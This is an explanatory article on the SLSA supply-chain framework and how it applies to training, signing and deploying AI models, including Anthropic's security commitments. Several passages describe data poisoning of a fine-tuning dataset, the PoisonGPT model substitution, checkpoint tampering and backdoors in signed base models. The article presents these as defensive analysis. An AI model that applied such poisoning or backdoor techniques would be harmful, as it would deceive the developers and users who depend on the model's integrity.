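# SLSA and the security of AI training and deployment pipelines

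## What is SLSA, and how do its levels work?

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is a specification for showing how software was produced and making it harder to tamper with before it reaches users. Google published the first version in 2021, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains it. Organisations use it to grade their own build systems and to decide which outside software to accept. AI developers, including Anthropic, have cited it as a baseline for securing the systems that train and serve models.

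### The software supply chain and its weak points

A software supply chain is the sequence of steps that ends in a finished program. People write source code and keep it in a repository, a store that records every change. A build system takes the source, pulls in dependencies (packages that other people wrote) and produces an artifact, a file or set of files such as an installable package or a container image. A distribution channel, often a public registry such as npm for JavaScript, then delivers the artifact to anyone who requests it by name. Each dependency has its own supply chain, so the whole forms a branching graph.

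The threat diagram in the current SLSA specification marks nine points on this path, lettered A to I, with a known example for each.

| Point of attack | Known example | What SLSA offers |
|---|---|---|
| A. Producer | SpySheriff, sold as anti-spyware, was itself malicious | Nothing direct |
| B. Authoring and review | A SushiSwap contractor pushed a commit that diverted cryptocurrency | Two-person review |
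| C. Source code management | An attacker took over PHP's own git server and added two malicious commits | A better-protected source platform |
| D. External build parameters | An attacker published The Great Suspender from code other than its stated source | Provenance naming the real source |
| E. Build process | SolarWinds | A hardened build platform |
| F. Artifact publication | An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious Codecov file straight to the download location | Provenance that fails to match |
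| G. Distribution channel | A researcher ran registry mirrors that could have served malicious packages | The same check, made by the consumer |
| H. Package selection | An attacker uploaded a package with a name close to Browserify's | Nothing direct |
| I. Usage | Attackers log in with default credentials | Nothing |

At SolarWinds, attackers compromised the build platform and installed an implant that injected malicious code during each build. Signing the finished product does not protect against this, because a signature shows only that the file has not changed since it was signed, and the malicious code was added before then.

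SLSA requires evidence about how an artifact was produced. An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact. Provenance is an attestation that records which platform built the artifact, from which inputs and with which parameters. Most of SLSA consists of rules about how far a consumer can trust that record.

### From one ladder to separate tracks

Google introduced SLSA on 16 June 2021 in *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity*. It modelled the framework on Binary Authorization for Borg, an internal system that it had used for more than eight years and required for all its production workloads. Google donated SLSA to the OpenSSF the same year (Google, 2023).

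Version 0.1 had a single ladder of four levels. SLSA 1 required an automated build that generated provenance. SLSA 2 added version control and a hosted build service that authenticated the provenance. SLSA 3 required source and build platforms to meet set standards, and Google expected auditors to certify that they did. SLSA 4, the "ideal end state", required two-person review of every change and a hermetic build. A hermetic build is roughly one with no network access, so that the list of dependencies in the provenance is complete. At this level Google also encouraged, but did not strictly require, reproducible builds, which produce bit-for-bit identical output when repeated.

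The earlier levels were awkward to use because each combined requirements for source, build and provenance with a set of common requirements. A team that improved its build system could not reach a higher level until it had also met the other requirements. Version 1.0, which SLSA (2023) announced on 19 April 2023 as the first stable release, split the requirements into tracks. Each track covers one aspect of supply-chain security and has its own levels. Only the Build track was ready for that release, and its three levels correspond roughly to the old levels 1 to 3 without the source requirements.

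SLSA version 1.0 dropped the old level 4. According to SLSA's notes on that version, the source requirements and hermetic builds would probably have needed further changes that broke early adopters' work, so the maintainers chose to ship a small, stable base first. They conceded that the result was "less ambitious". SLSA's old requirements table shows that level 4 also required "parameterless" builds. Version 1.0 instead lets users pass parameters to a build and leaves the consumer to compare them with expected values. It also added instructions for verifying provenance, which version 0.1 lacked. This was a major omission because provenance stops most attacks only if somebody checks it.

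SLSA (2025) released version 1.1 in April 2025, which clarified the threat model and the verification procedure. In November 2025, SLSA (2025) published version 1.2, which is still current and added a Source track that brought back two-person review. Hermetic builds, pinned dependencies, complete dependency lists and reproducibility remain candidates for a possible Build L4.

### The Build track, level by level

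The Build levels depend on a division between the users of a build platform, the system that runs a build, and the platform's control plane. A user, called a tenant, requests a build and sets its external parameters, such as which repository to build from. The control plane reads those parameters, fetches the first dependencies, creates a build environment and starts the build. The tenant's own steps then run inside that environment and can do anything there. SLSA treats the tenant as untrusted and the control plane as trusted, and each higher level gives the tenant less chance to falsify the record.

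Build L0 has no requirements. It covers test builds that a developer makes and runs on one machine.

Build L1 requires provenance to exist. The producer must follow a consistent build process, so that others can work out what a correct build looks like, and must distribute the provenance to consumers. The platform must generate the provenance automatically and identify the output by its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the file's contents change. The provenance does not have to be signed. L1 provenance catches mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that never reached the official repository, but SLSA's *Security levels* calls it "trivial to bypass or forge".

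Build L2 addresses tampering after the build. The producer must run its builds on a hosted platform, such as GitHub Actions or Google Cloud Build, rather than on people's workstations. The platform must generate and sign the provenance, and the consumer must check that it is authentic. An attacker who uses stolen credentials to upload a doctored file, as happened at Codecov, then has no valid provenance for it. The platform must also have some control that stops tenants from altering the provenance, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for that control. L2 is meant to deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. According to SLSA's blog, npm began supporting provenance at this level in 2023.

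Build L3 addresses tampering during the build. The producer's only new duty is to choose a platform that qualifies. The platform has to keep its signing key in a secure store that the tenant's build steps cannot reach, and the control plane must generate or verify nearly every field of the provenance. (The tenant's build may still report the digest of its own output, which is harmless, since any build could have copied in a finished file and passed it out again.) The platform must also isolate builds from one another, even within a single project:

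- No build can access the platform's secrets, such as the provenance signing key.
- Two builds that overlap in time cannot influence each other, for example by altering each other's memory.
- No build can persist into, or influence, the environment of a later build. The platform must create a fresh environment every time.
- No build can insert false entries into a cache that another build uses, an attack known as cache poisoning. The output must be identical with or without the cache.
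- The platform cannot open services that allow remote influence on a build, unless the provenance records all such interactions as external parameters.

Build platforms cache intermediate results to avoid repeating work. Suppose the platform files each result under the digest of the source file alone. An attacker can then compile `auth.cc` with a compiler flag that makes its login check always succeed, and the platform saves the result. The next legitimate build of `auth.cc` reuses the sabotaged version, and its provenance looks normal. SLSA recommends filing each entry under all of its inputs, including the compiler and flags, and either letting only the control plane write to the cache or requiring L3 provenance for every entry.

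Despite its name, "hardened builds", L3 ensures only that a well-intentioned build runs securely. It does not stop a producer from designing a careless one. The build may still download anything from the internet, and the list of what it downloaded is only "best effort". L3 also does not cover someone who controls the build platform itself, such as a malicious administrator. SolarWinds is therefore a weaker example of what L3 prevents than the threat diagram implies, because a fresh environment for every build would remove an implant left in the build environment but not one in the control plane.

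### The Source track

If source code has been sabotaged, even a perfect build will produce sabotaged software with accurate provenance. The Source track, added in version 1.2, grades how the source code was produced. Most of its requirements apply to the source control system, a service such as GitHub or GitLab that hosts the repository and enforces rules on it.

Source L1 requires version control, which gives every revision a permanent identity. Source L2 requires a continuous, immutable history. The system must block "force pushes", which rewrite a branch's past, and prevent anyone from moving a release tag to different code. It also issues source provenance for each new revision at the time of the change, recording who made the change and which controls were in force. Without these rules, an attacker could add a malicious commit, publish a release from it and then erase the commit.

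Source L3 requires an organisation to enforce its own rules continuously, such as a rule that every change must pass its tests. If an administrator switches a control off to push something through, continuity restarts only when the control is switched back on, and the organisation can make no claim for the revisions in between.

At Source L4, two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch, either the author and a reviewer or two reviewers. If the author edits the proposal after approval, someone must review the final version too. Approval in one repository or branch does not carry over to another. Organisations may exempt trusted robots, such as one that updates dependencies. Two colluding insiders can defeat the rule, and so can a reviewer who approves without looking. The specification lists both as threats it does not address.

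Consumers see the outcome in a short summary attestation that states the revision's level. Version 1.2's list of permitted values for that level stops at Source L3, although the track goes up to L4.

### Inside a provenance file

The specification's running example is an imaginary package called MyPackage, whose official source is the repository `good/my-package`. Simplified, its provenance might contain the following:

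```
subject:               my-package-1.2.3.tar.gz, sha256 5678...
buildType:             GitHub Actions workflow
externalParameters:    repository good/my-package
                       tag v1.2.3
                       workflow release.yml
resolvedDependencies:  good/my-package at commit 7fd1a60b...
builder.id:            GitHub Actions, GitHub-hosted machine
```

The `subject` ties the record to one exact file by its digest. The file's name proves nothing, since anyone can rename a file.

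The `buildType` identifies the template for the build, which readers need to know to interpret the other fields. For example, the word "workflow" has a specific meaning on GitHub Actions but may have none on another platform.

Everything that a user of the platform could set goes into `externalParameters`. These values are untrusted, so the consumer has to check them. The list must be complete at Build L3, but SLSA recommends keeping it short. For example, if a producer stores compiler flags in the repository with the code, the consumer only has to check the repository.

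The `resolvedDependencies` field lists the artifacts that the build fetched, with their digests. It also records what the parameters referred to at build time. For a tag or branch name, which can later point to different code, it gives the commit identifier, which always refers to the same code.

Finally, `builder.id` identifies the build platform, including all the software, hardware and people that a consumer has to trust. It alone determines the Build level. A platform with a stricter and a looser mode must give each mode its own identifier, so that builds from the looser mode can't be mistaken for builds from the stricter one.

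SLSA recommends wrapping this record in the format of in-toto, a supply-chain security framework hosted at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. An in-toto attestation has three layers: an outer envelope that carries the signature, a statement that names the subject, and a predicate that holds the content, in this case the SLSA provenance. Other predicates can record test results or code reviews in the same format. Model signing attaches a bare signature to an AI model, which conveys less because the signer and checker have to agree separately on what it means.

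Many projects create the signature with Sigstore, a free signing service. The build workflow proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, which issues a short-lived certificate naming that workflow, so maintainers do not have to guard a private key for years. A public log called Rekor records the signature, and nobody can delete the entry unnoticed. The consumer then checks whether the certificate names the expected workflow.

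### Checking a package

Suppose a company wants to install MyPackage 1.2.3. Its verifier, a program that does the checking, needs two things in advance. One is a set of roots of trust, a list of which keys may sign for which build platforms and how far the company trusts each. (The company may trust a platform only to L2 even if its operator claims L3.) The other is a verification policy for this package, which SLSA calls "expectations": GitHub Actions must build it, from `good/my-package`, with `release.yml`. The verifier then works in this order:

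1. It checks the signature on the provenance against the roots of trust.
2. It computes the digest of the downloaded file and compares it with the `subject`.
3. It confirms that the predicate is SLSA provenance in the right version.
4. It looks up the signing key and `builder.id` in the roots of trust to find the Build level, and falls back to L1 if they are not there.
5. It compares the builder, the source repository, the `buildType` and the `externalParameters` with the policy, and rejects any parameter that it does not recognise.
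6. If the company wishes, it repeats the exercise for the dependencies.

If an attacker replaces the file after the build but leaves the original provenance, the signature check in step 1 still passes, but step 2 fails because the new file has a different digest. If the attacker also edits the provenance to show the new digest, step 1 fails because the signature no longer matches the provenance.

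A build from a fork passes more of the verifier's checks. The attacker copies the repository to `evilfork/my-package`, adds malicious code and runs the build on GitHub Actions. The platform and its signature are genuine, the digest matches, and the build gets as high a level as the real package. Only step 5 fails, because the provenance names the wrong repository. A verifier that stopped at step 4 would accept the malware. Step 5 also catches a build from an unprotected experimental branch, or one with a malicious compiler flag.

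Much therefore depends on where the policy comes from. A verifier can accept the first version it sees and raise an alert when later provenance differs, which is easy but doesn't help if the first version was bad. Alternatively, the producer can declare the policy. An attacker who takes over the producer's account may then be able to change it, so SLSA suggests requiring a second person to approve changes. In the Go language, finding a trustworthy policy is mostly not a problem, because a package's name is the address of its repository.

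If the registry verifies packages at upload, every user benefits, and SLSA recommends this wherever possible. But this check doesn't protect against an attacker who has compromised the registry, so the consumer has to verify the download as well.

### What a level leaves open

A SLSA level describes how an artifact was produced, not how good its code is. A program full of security holes, or one designed to steal passwords, can reach Build L3 if it is built on a qualifying platform. Mike Lieberman warned in a 2022 post on SLSA's blog that a team cannot generate an attestation and "magically be protected". In May 2026, attackers published malicious npm packages that carried valid provenance.

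A package's SLSA level does not apply to its dependencies, and their levels do not affect its own. An L3 package can therefore contain a library with no provenance. The maintainers chose this deliberately because, if L3 required L3 dependencies, no package could reach it until everything upstream had, including the compilers used to build its compiler. The drawback is that no single level covers a program and all its dependencies.

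The maintainers are working on this gap. SLSA's draft Dependency track would grade how an organisation takes in outside packages. At L1 the organisation would keep an inventory of them, and by L3 it would screen them through a process that developers cannot bypass and a hostile package cannot subvert. A draft Build Environment track would use hardware measurements to detect tampering with the machines that run builds.

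## How can SLSA be applied to training and deploying a model?

SLSA can cover any fixed file or set of files, including model weights, with the training run treated as the build. Google proposed this mapping in October 2023, arguing that inspecting a finished model cannot show whether someone has tampered with it. The weights are a long list of numbers, and nobody can work out from them how the model will respond to every input. Users therefore need evidence of how the producer made the model.

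### Training as a build

| SLSA term | Ordinary package | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Compiling and packaging | A training run |
| Output | An installable file | Weights, with their configuration files |
| Source | Program code | Training code, including the model's architecture |
| Dependencies | Libraries | Datasets, a base model, the training framework |
| External parameters | Repository and tag | The same, plus training settings and the choice of data |
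| Build platform | GitHub Actions | The computing cluster and the software that runs jobs on it |
| Distribution channel | npm | A model hub such as Hugging Face, or an internal store |
| Consumer | Whoever installs the package | The serving system, or the next training run |

In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) worked out in detail for Google how to apply SLSA to AI models. A model in production is usually the product of several builds. One job cleans the raw data, another trains a base model, and a third fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A last job may quantize the model, rounding its weights to shorter numbers so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Each job writes new files with new digests, so each needs its own provenance that lists the previous job's output among its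 inputs. If a team quantizes a model without recording the step, nothing connects the deployed files to the training run. When people rate a model's answers during training, their ratings also shape the weights, so they should be recorded too.

Google argued in 2023 that SLSA needs no special extensions for machine learning, although it conceded that the specification needed better ways to describe datasets and pretrained models. SLSA has no official track for models, and its working draft does not add one, so a developer who wants to claim a level for a model has to use the ordinary Build track. This is simple for a small model that trains without specialised chips, because training can run on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud Build like any other build. Google's experimental tooling in 2023 supported only smaller models.

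### Checking provenance before deployment

Google checks the provenance of ordinary software before it runs, using Binary Authorization for Borg, the internal system on which it modelled SLSA. Borg manages the jobs on Google's production machines, and Binary Authorization lets a program run there only if it satisfies a policy. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, more than one person must have approved the code, an approved and hardened system must have built it, and the provenance must identify all the source code and reveal any tampering. The policies also prevent one person from changing a job's configuration alone. Google designed these checks to protect against insiders and against outsiders who take over an insider's workstation.

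The same gate can work for models. In April 2024 Google was in the process of signing provenance that ties each model to the service account (an account used by a program, not a person) that trained it. A serving system can then reject weights without the expected signature, so an insider cannot overwrite a model's weights unnoticed. A training system can also apply a policy that rejects unapproved datasets or base models of unknown origin before the run starts. This avoids wasting a training run on a problem that might otherwise be found only at launch review.

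Chaudhuri and colleagues were also considering running a model's evaluations on protected hardware and publishing the scores as in-toto attestations. A deployment policy could then require a signed test result for the exact weights being deployed. At the time, anyone relying on an evaluation had to trust the evaluator.

### Where training differs from an ordinary build

Unlike a software build, which usually follows a script and finishes quickly, a large training run can occupy many machines for weeks, and engineers intervene while it runs. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that training is often a series of ad hoc steps across several systems, with no central configuration that records them. Because restarting is expensive, many training libraries let engineers "sideload" new data or code into a running job.

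Sideloading is hard to reconcile with Build L3, which forbids outside influence on a build unless the external parameters record it. A platform could comply by logging every intervention as a parameter, but the consumer would then have to judge a long list of changes instead of comparing a few values with a policy. L3 also requires isolation, which is harder to achieve on specialised hardware, and requires the software that generates the provenance to run outside the control of whoever started the job. Google concluded that high SLSA levels would require custom, reusable training platforms that support AI chips.

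Attackers can also tamper with checkpoints, the copies of the weights that training software periodically saves so that an interrupted job can resume. An attacker who alters a checkpoint and then interrupts the job can make it continue from the altered copy. Google's signing library can sign every checkpoint, but in 2024 it did not do so by default because the files can be huge and signing them causes delays. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing checkpoints and verifying them before any later stage of training. One way to fit this into SLSA is to treat each restart as a new build that has the checkpoint as a dependency.

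Repeating a large training run does not normally produce the same weights bit for bit, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. A model can still reach Build L3, since SLSA doesn't require reproducible builds. However, consumers lose a safeguard available for much ordinary software, where a second, independent platform can repeat a build and confirm the first platform's provenance. For a large model, the repeat would cost about as much as the original and would probably still not match, so consumers have to trust the training platform's own record.

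Applying SLSA to datasets is even harder. Many are too large for people to review after every change, and tools for versioning data are less mature than those for code, so a dataset's contents can change while its version number stays the same. Some datasets, such as search logs, grow continuously. How much detail to record is also unclear, and Google left the choice open in 2024. A dataset's name takes almost no space but doesn't identify its exact contents. A separate digest for every example would let an investigator check whether a run used a particular document, but would take more space and more work to generate.

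CoSAI recommends a manifest that lists each data source with its version, origin, checksums, token counts (a measure of the amount of text) and preprocessing steps. It also recommends a tamper-proof record of how much data comes from each type of source, for example 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone could alter the model's behaviour by changing these proportions, without modifying any data file.

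### Datasets fetched during training

The list of resolved dependencies is only "best effort" through Build L3, so a model can reach that level even if its training script downloads a dataset during the run and the platform fails to list it. A run may therefore have used datasets that are missing from its L3 provenance.

Recording a dataset's address without its digest is little better. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites research on datasets that consist of links to files elsewhere on the web. An attacker can buy an expired domain and serve poisoned files from the same address. A producer can avoid both problems by downloading the data before training, recording its digest and cutting off the network during training, but no current Build level requires this.

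Chaudhuri and colleagues compare three ways to record which files a run actually reads. Developers can build logging into the libraries that load data and save checkpoints, but a job may read files without using those libraries. Storage systems can log every file access, but it is then difficult to match each access to a model. The most reliable option is a sandbox that blocks any file not on a declared list, but every team has to run its jobs inside it, and Google expected full sandboxing of training to be "difficult and costly". Google was exploring the storage logs as a supplement.

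### Signing a model

Signing is simpler than full provenance, and the tools for it are further along. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a stable signing library in April 2025, and the OpenSSF turned its signature format into a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), that June. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it, the process runs as follows:

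1. The signing tool computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. Datasets can go in as well.
2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest, either with a key that the producer manages or through Sigstore.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.
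5. Before loading the model, the user's tool recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest and checks that the signature comes from the expected signer.

The user has to specify the expected signer in advance, because an attacker can also sign a malicious model and produce a valid signature. In the PoisonGPT demonstration, researchers altered a popular open model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name. A signature would have revealed the substitution only to users who checked who had signed the model.

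Google recommends verifying a model when someone uploads it to a hub, when a team picks it for deployment, and when another training run takes it as an input. Google adds the condition that the training infrastructure must be sound. If the training framework signs the weights as it writes them, verification can detect any later changes, but if the hub signs them at upload, weights that were tampered with between training and upload still get a valid signature.

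It is less clear who uses OMS. The announcement lists contributors at Google, HiddenLayer, NVIDIA, Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, but names no company that signs its released models this way. In April 2025 Google still described integration with model hubs and training frameworks as a plan. Hugging Face had earlier let developers sign uploads with GPG, an older encryption program, but few did. Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute this to the work of managing keys and to slower uploads.

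According to Google's 2023 post, adding provenance to a signature helps against attacks that signing does not cover, such as a compromised code repository or training process. Provenance also lets a developer who learns of a flaw in a training framework look up which models to retrain.

### An invented example

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model, `base-7b`, on its customer-support tickets. The company, the files and the digests here are all made up. In simplified form, the provenance might contain:

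```
subject:               helpdesk-7b weights, sha256 a41c...
buildType:             fine-tuning job
externalParameters:    repository example/helpdesk-train
                       settings finetune.yml
                       base model base-7b
                       dataset tickets-v3
resolvedDependencies:  example/helpdesk-train at commit 91be02...
                       base-7b, sha256 c3f9...
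                       tickets-v3, sha256 77d0...
                       training container, sha256 08aa...
builder.id:            company training cluster
```

The company also signs the model's files with OMS. Its serving system accepts the model only if the signature is valid, the digests match, and the provenance names the company's cluster, repository, base model and dataset.

If an employee replaces the weight file in storage with a doctored one, the new file's digest will match neither the OMS manifest nor the `subject`, and the serving system will not load it. The employee could instead fine-tune a malicious version on a private workstation and sign it personally. That signature would be valid but carry the wrong identity, and the employee could not produce provenance signed by the company's cluster.

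SLSA's checks don't detect data that was poisoned before its digest was computed. Suppose someone added 200 fake tickets to `tickets-v3` before the company computed its digest, so that the model recommends a fraudulent website whenever a customer mentions a certain product. Every check still passes, because the digest `77d0...` matches the poisoned dataset, the cluster trains on exactly that file, and the signatures are genuine.

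Three months later an analyst finds the fake tickets. The company searches its provenance for `77d0...` and finds `helpdesk-7b` and two other models, then follows their digests forward to the quantized copies in production. It now knows what to withdraw and retrain. But if another team had copied the tickets into a larger dataset, that dataset would have a different digest, and the search would miss it unless the team had recorded where the data came from. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore recommend giving each transformed dataset its own provenance, linked to the original. A talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, suggested that combining model signing with SLSA and other records could make such searches possible, even before an affected model reaches production.

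### Research prototypes

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) at Intel Labs built *Atlas*, a prototype that protects a pipeline while it runs. They assume that a developer rents computing from a provider that may be compromised. Atlas runs the training code in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates its memory from the rest of the machine. It computes digests of everything that enters and leaves the environment, and at the end of each step it signs a record with a key that the environment generated. Each record contains the digests of the records for its inputs, so the records form a chain from the deployed model back to the data. A verifier checks the signatures and digests, then the evidence from the hardware, then the chain as far back as its policy requires.

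The Atlas prototype slowed training by less than 8%. Caching and parallel processing cut verification time by up to half compared with an unoptimised version. The tests were preliminary and involved fine-tuning only two kinds of model: BERT, an older language model, and a model that ranks search results, whose larger versions build on models of about two billion parameters (weights). Training across several protected machines and fuller coverage of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, were left for future work. A large training run depends on both, so the 8% figure is weak evidence of how much Atlas would slow a frontier developer's training.

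Sentry is a working software library designed to hash models faster. Ordinary signing tools hash a model as one long stream on the CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor. Gan and Ghodsi report that this took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, which discourages people from checking a model every time they load it. Sentry hashes the model on the GPU, where the model has to go anyway. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel and combines the results in pairs until a single digest remains.

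The fastest version of Sentry was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU method. The 269-fold speedup was with the hash function SHA-3, which was slow on the CPU. With the widely used SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions, the speedup on the same GPU was at most about 30-fold. Sentry needed only 54 MB of extra memory for an 8.6 GB model.

Training software shuffles its data, so Sentry checks datasets with a hash whose results can be added up in any order. It keeps a running total for each data provider and compares that total with the signed value at the end. Loading and checking data was up to 27 times as fast for images and 10 times as fast for text. However, a mismatch appears only after a full pass through the dataset, when the model has already trained on the altered examples. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA chips, and the largest model tested was GPT2-XL, which is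 far smaller than today's leading models.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every outside model, dataset or package must pass before it enters a company's systems. The gate checks signatures and provenance where they exist, scans for malicious code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the item. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can execute code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If a trial run in a sandbox then shows suspicious behaviour, such as unexpected network connections, the gate blocks it. The paper presents only a design and reports no test results. Tests were planned on a reconstructed attack on the PyTorch framework, a collection of malicious models from Hugging Face and some deliberately backdoored models.

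Tan and colleagues included the backdoored models because integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the creator of an open base model plants a backdoor and then signs the model, the signature is genuine. A company that fine-tunes the model may inherit the backdoor even if its provenance is accurate for every step it carried out. The company may not be able to trace the problem further back, since Tan and colleagues note that records of how outside models were trained are often incomplete or impossible to verify. Their gate can quarantine a model with too little evidence behind it, but they accept that finding a subtle backdoor may require tests designed for the model's task.

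## How do AI developers use SLSA to protect weights and pipelines?

In July 2023, Anthropic compared training a model to building software, three months before Google published a similar comparison. Anthropic has since cited SLSA in some of its security commitments but not others, and it has not described its build pipeline in detail. Those commitments mostly concern the theft of model weights, but SLSA protects more against tampering than theft.

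### Anthropic's 2023 proposals

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called SLSA and the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) the "gold-standard" for secure development. SSDF, a set of practices from the US standards body NIST, covers how an organisation develops software in general, while SLSA requires evidence about each artifact. Anthropic argued that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to producing and deploying software, so both frameworks would largely carry over. Together they would give every deployed model a chain of custody leading back to its developer. Anthropic said it was implementing both, and it wanted NIST to extend SSDF to cover model development.

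"Almost identical" was too strong, because large training runs are hard to fit into the higher SLSA Build levels. Tracing a model to its developer is a modest goal, since a signature on the weights is enough for that, while tracing it to particular code and data requires full provenance.

Anthropic also proposed that governments require the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from to follow both frameworks. Many AI developers rent computers from US cloud providers, so a condition in government contracts would reach much of the industry before any law did. The precedent was Executive Order 14028 (2021), which led the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set security rules for federal software purchases. According to Anthropic, software companies invested heavily in meeting SSDF to keep their contracts.

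That precedent weakened in January 2026, when the OMB issued memorandum M-26-05 and rescinded its rule requiring suppliers to attest that they followed practices drawn from SSDF. Each agency now decides what assurance to ask for and may still request the old attestation.

### SLSA in the Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* took effect in September 2023 and defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Anthropic committed that, before training such a model, it would make theft of the weights unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states.

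An appendix to that version referred to SSDF and SLSA and called for a strict inventory of all software components, a secure build pipeline and "cryptographic signature enforcement at deployment time", which means that production systems do not run anything without a valid signature. SLSA cannot deliver the "tamper-proof infrastructure" that these measures were supposed to produce, because even Build L3 does not protect against someone who controls the build platform.

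In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new ASL-3 security standard no longer named SLSA and listed broader subjects, including software inventory, supply chain security, "artifact integrity" and "binary authorization", the kind of check that Google runs on its production machines. SSDF remained on a list of guidance to follow "where appropriate". Anthropic said it now preferred to specify outcomes so that it could change its safeguards as its understanding of the risks improved.

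One outside critic objected that the new standard was vaguer and had replaced specific promises with security themes that committed Anthropic to little. The critic also pointed out that Anthropic had promised a fuller list of its ASL-3 measures once the research organisation RAND published a report on securing weights. RAND had published the report in May 2024, but Anthropic had not released the list.

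Another reader agreed that the rewrite had lost specifics but said it was clearer about which attackers Anthropic had to stop and how it would validate its defences. The critic then changed position, reasoning that nobody yet knew which measures would work best, so a company that committed to particular ones would waste effort. The critic now thought it better to commit to a standard of protection, although a strong commitment of that kind would need outside auditors.

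The case for flexibility is reasonable, but flexibility makes the audits more important. An outsider who knows that a company has promised Build L3 can ask for the provenance and check it. But "artifact integrity" has no agreed test, so someone with access has to judge whether the company has achieved it.

### The 2025 ASL-3 report

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 security controls that Anthropic added. SLSA appears again in one sentence of the report, in a summary of measures that Anthropic had implemented. That sentence describes a secure build pipeline with signature verification "using the SLSA framework" as important for pipeline security.

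The sentence doesn't give a track or level. Since provenance at Build L1 can be unsigned, the mention of signatures suggests L2 or L3, but the signatures might cover only the finished programs and not their provenance. It is also unclear whether the pipeline handles model weights or just ordinary software. The difference between L2 and L3 matters because at L2 an attacker who gets malicious code into a build might be able to forge the provenance too.

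*Kettle* (2026) makes a more specific claim about its system for producing verifiable builds, which targets Build L3. The system's control software runs in its own virtual machine and starts a fresh, hardware-protected virtual machine for each build, so a build never runs alongside the software that assembles its provenance. The processor then signs a report containing the provenance's digest, with a key that no build step can reach. A reader can compare each of these features with an L3 requirement.

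Anthropic reports that third parties audited an early design of its ASL-3 security controls and recommended improvements, and that it holds certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. It mentions no assessment against SLSA.

### Where Anthropic's policy stands in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, mentions neither SLSA nor SSDF. Anthropic writes that fixed lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid". It now recommends that developers present a strong argument that stolen weights will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

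Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though the specifics may change. These protections include the SLSA pipeline, but the policy doesn't require it specifically, so Anthropic could replace it with something at least as strong.

Anthropic also describes its security in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the protection of weights. It wrote the framework in response to SB 53, a California law that has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. The absence of SLSA from Anthropic's voluntary policy is therefore weak evidence about what its engineers use.

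Anthropic's more concrete plans are in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of public goals last updated on 19 October 2026. The public version doesn't mention SLSA, but Anthropic withheld some details to avoid helping attackers. The main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. These improvements would harden internal systems against attempts to compromise weights or training. In October, Anthropic added goals for physical datacenter security and platform security because it is building more of its own datacenters.

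The same update describes a prototype for verifying inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. A serving system can use SLSA provenance to check a weight file before loading it, but provenance cannot show that the system used that file for a particular answer. An attacker who controlled the server could load the approved model and then send some requests to another one. Anthropic's prototype runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights.

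While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The signatures have caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch", which shows that they can detect accidental corruption in live traffic but does not test them against an attacker. Anthropic has not said how reliably the prototype would detect a substituted model.

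Anthropic also aims, by January 2027, to have centralised records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for sabotage and other security threats. Records like these could capture changes engineers make during a training run, which are difficult to fit into SLSA provenance.

### Tampering and theft

SLSA protects an artifact's integrity, which theft does not affect. A stolen copy of a model has the same digest as the original, and its signature and provenance remain valid. A thief could use them to convince a buyer that the weights are genuine.

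Anthropic has proposed obligations for AI developers that count both the theft and the malicious modification of a model's weights as critical safety incidents. Its ASL-3 security standard, however, concentrates on theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company activated ASL-3, required it to be "highly protected" against non-state attackers trying to steal weights.

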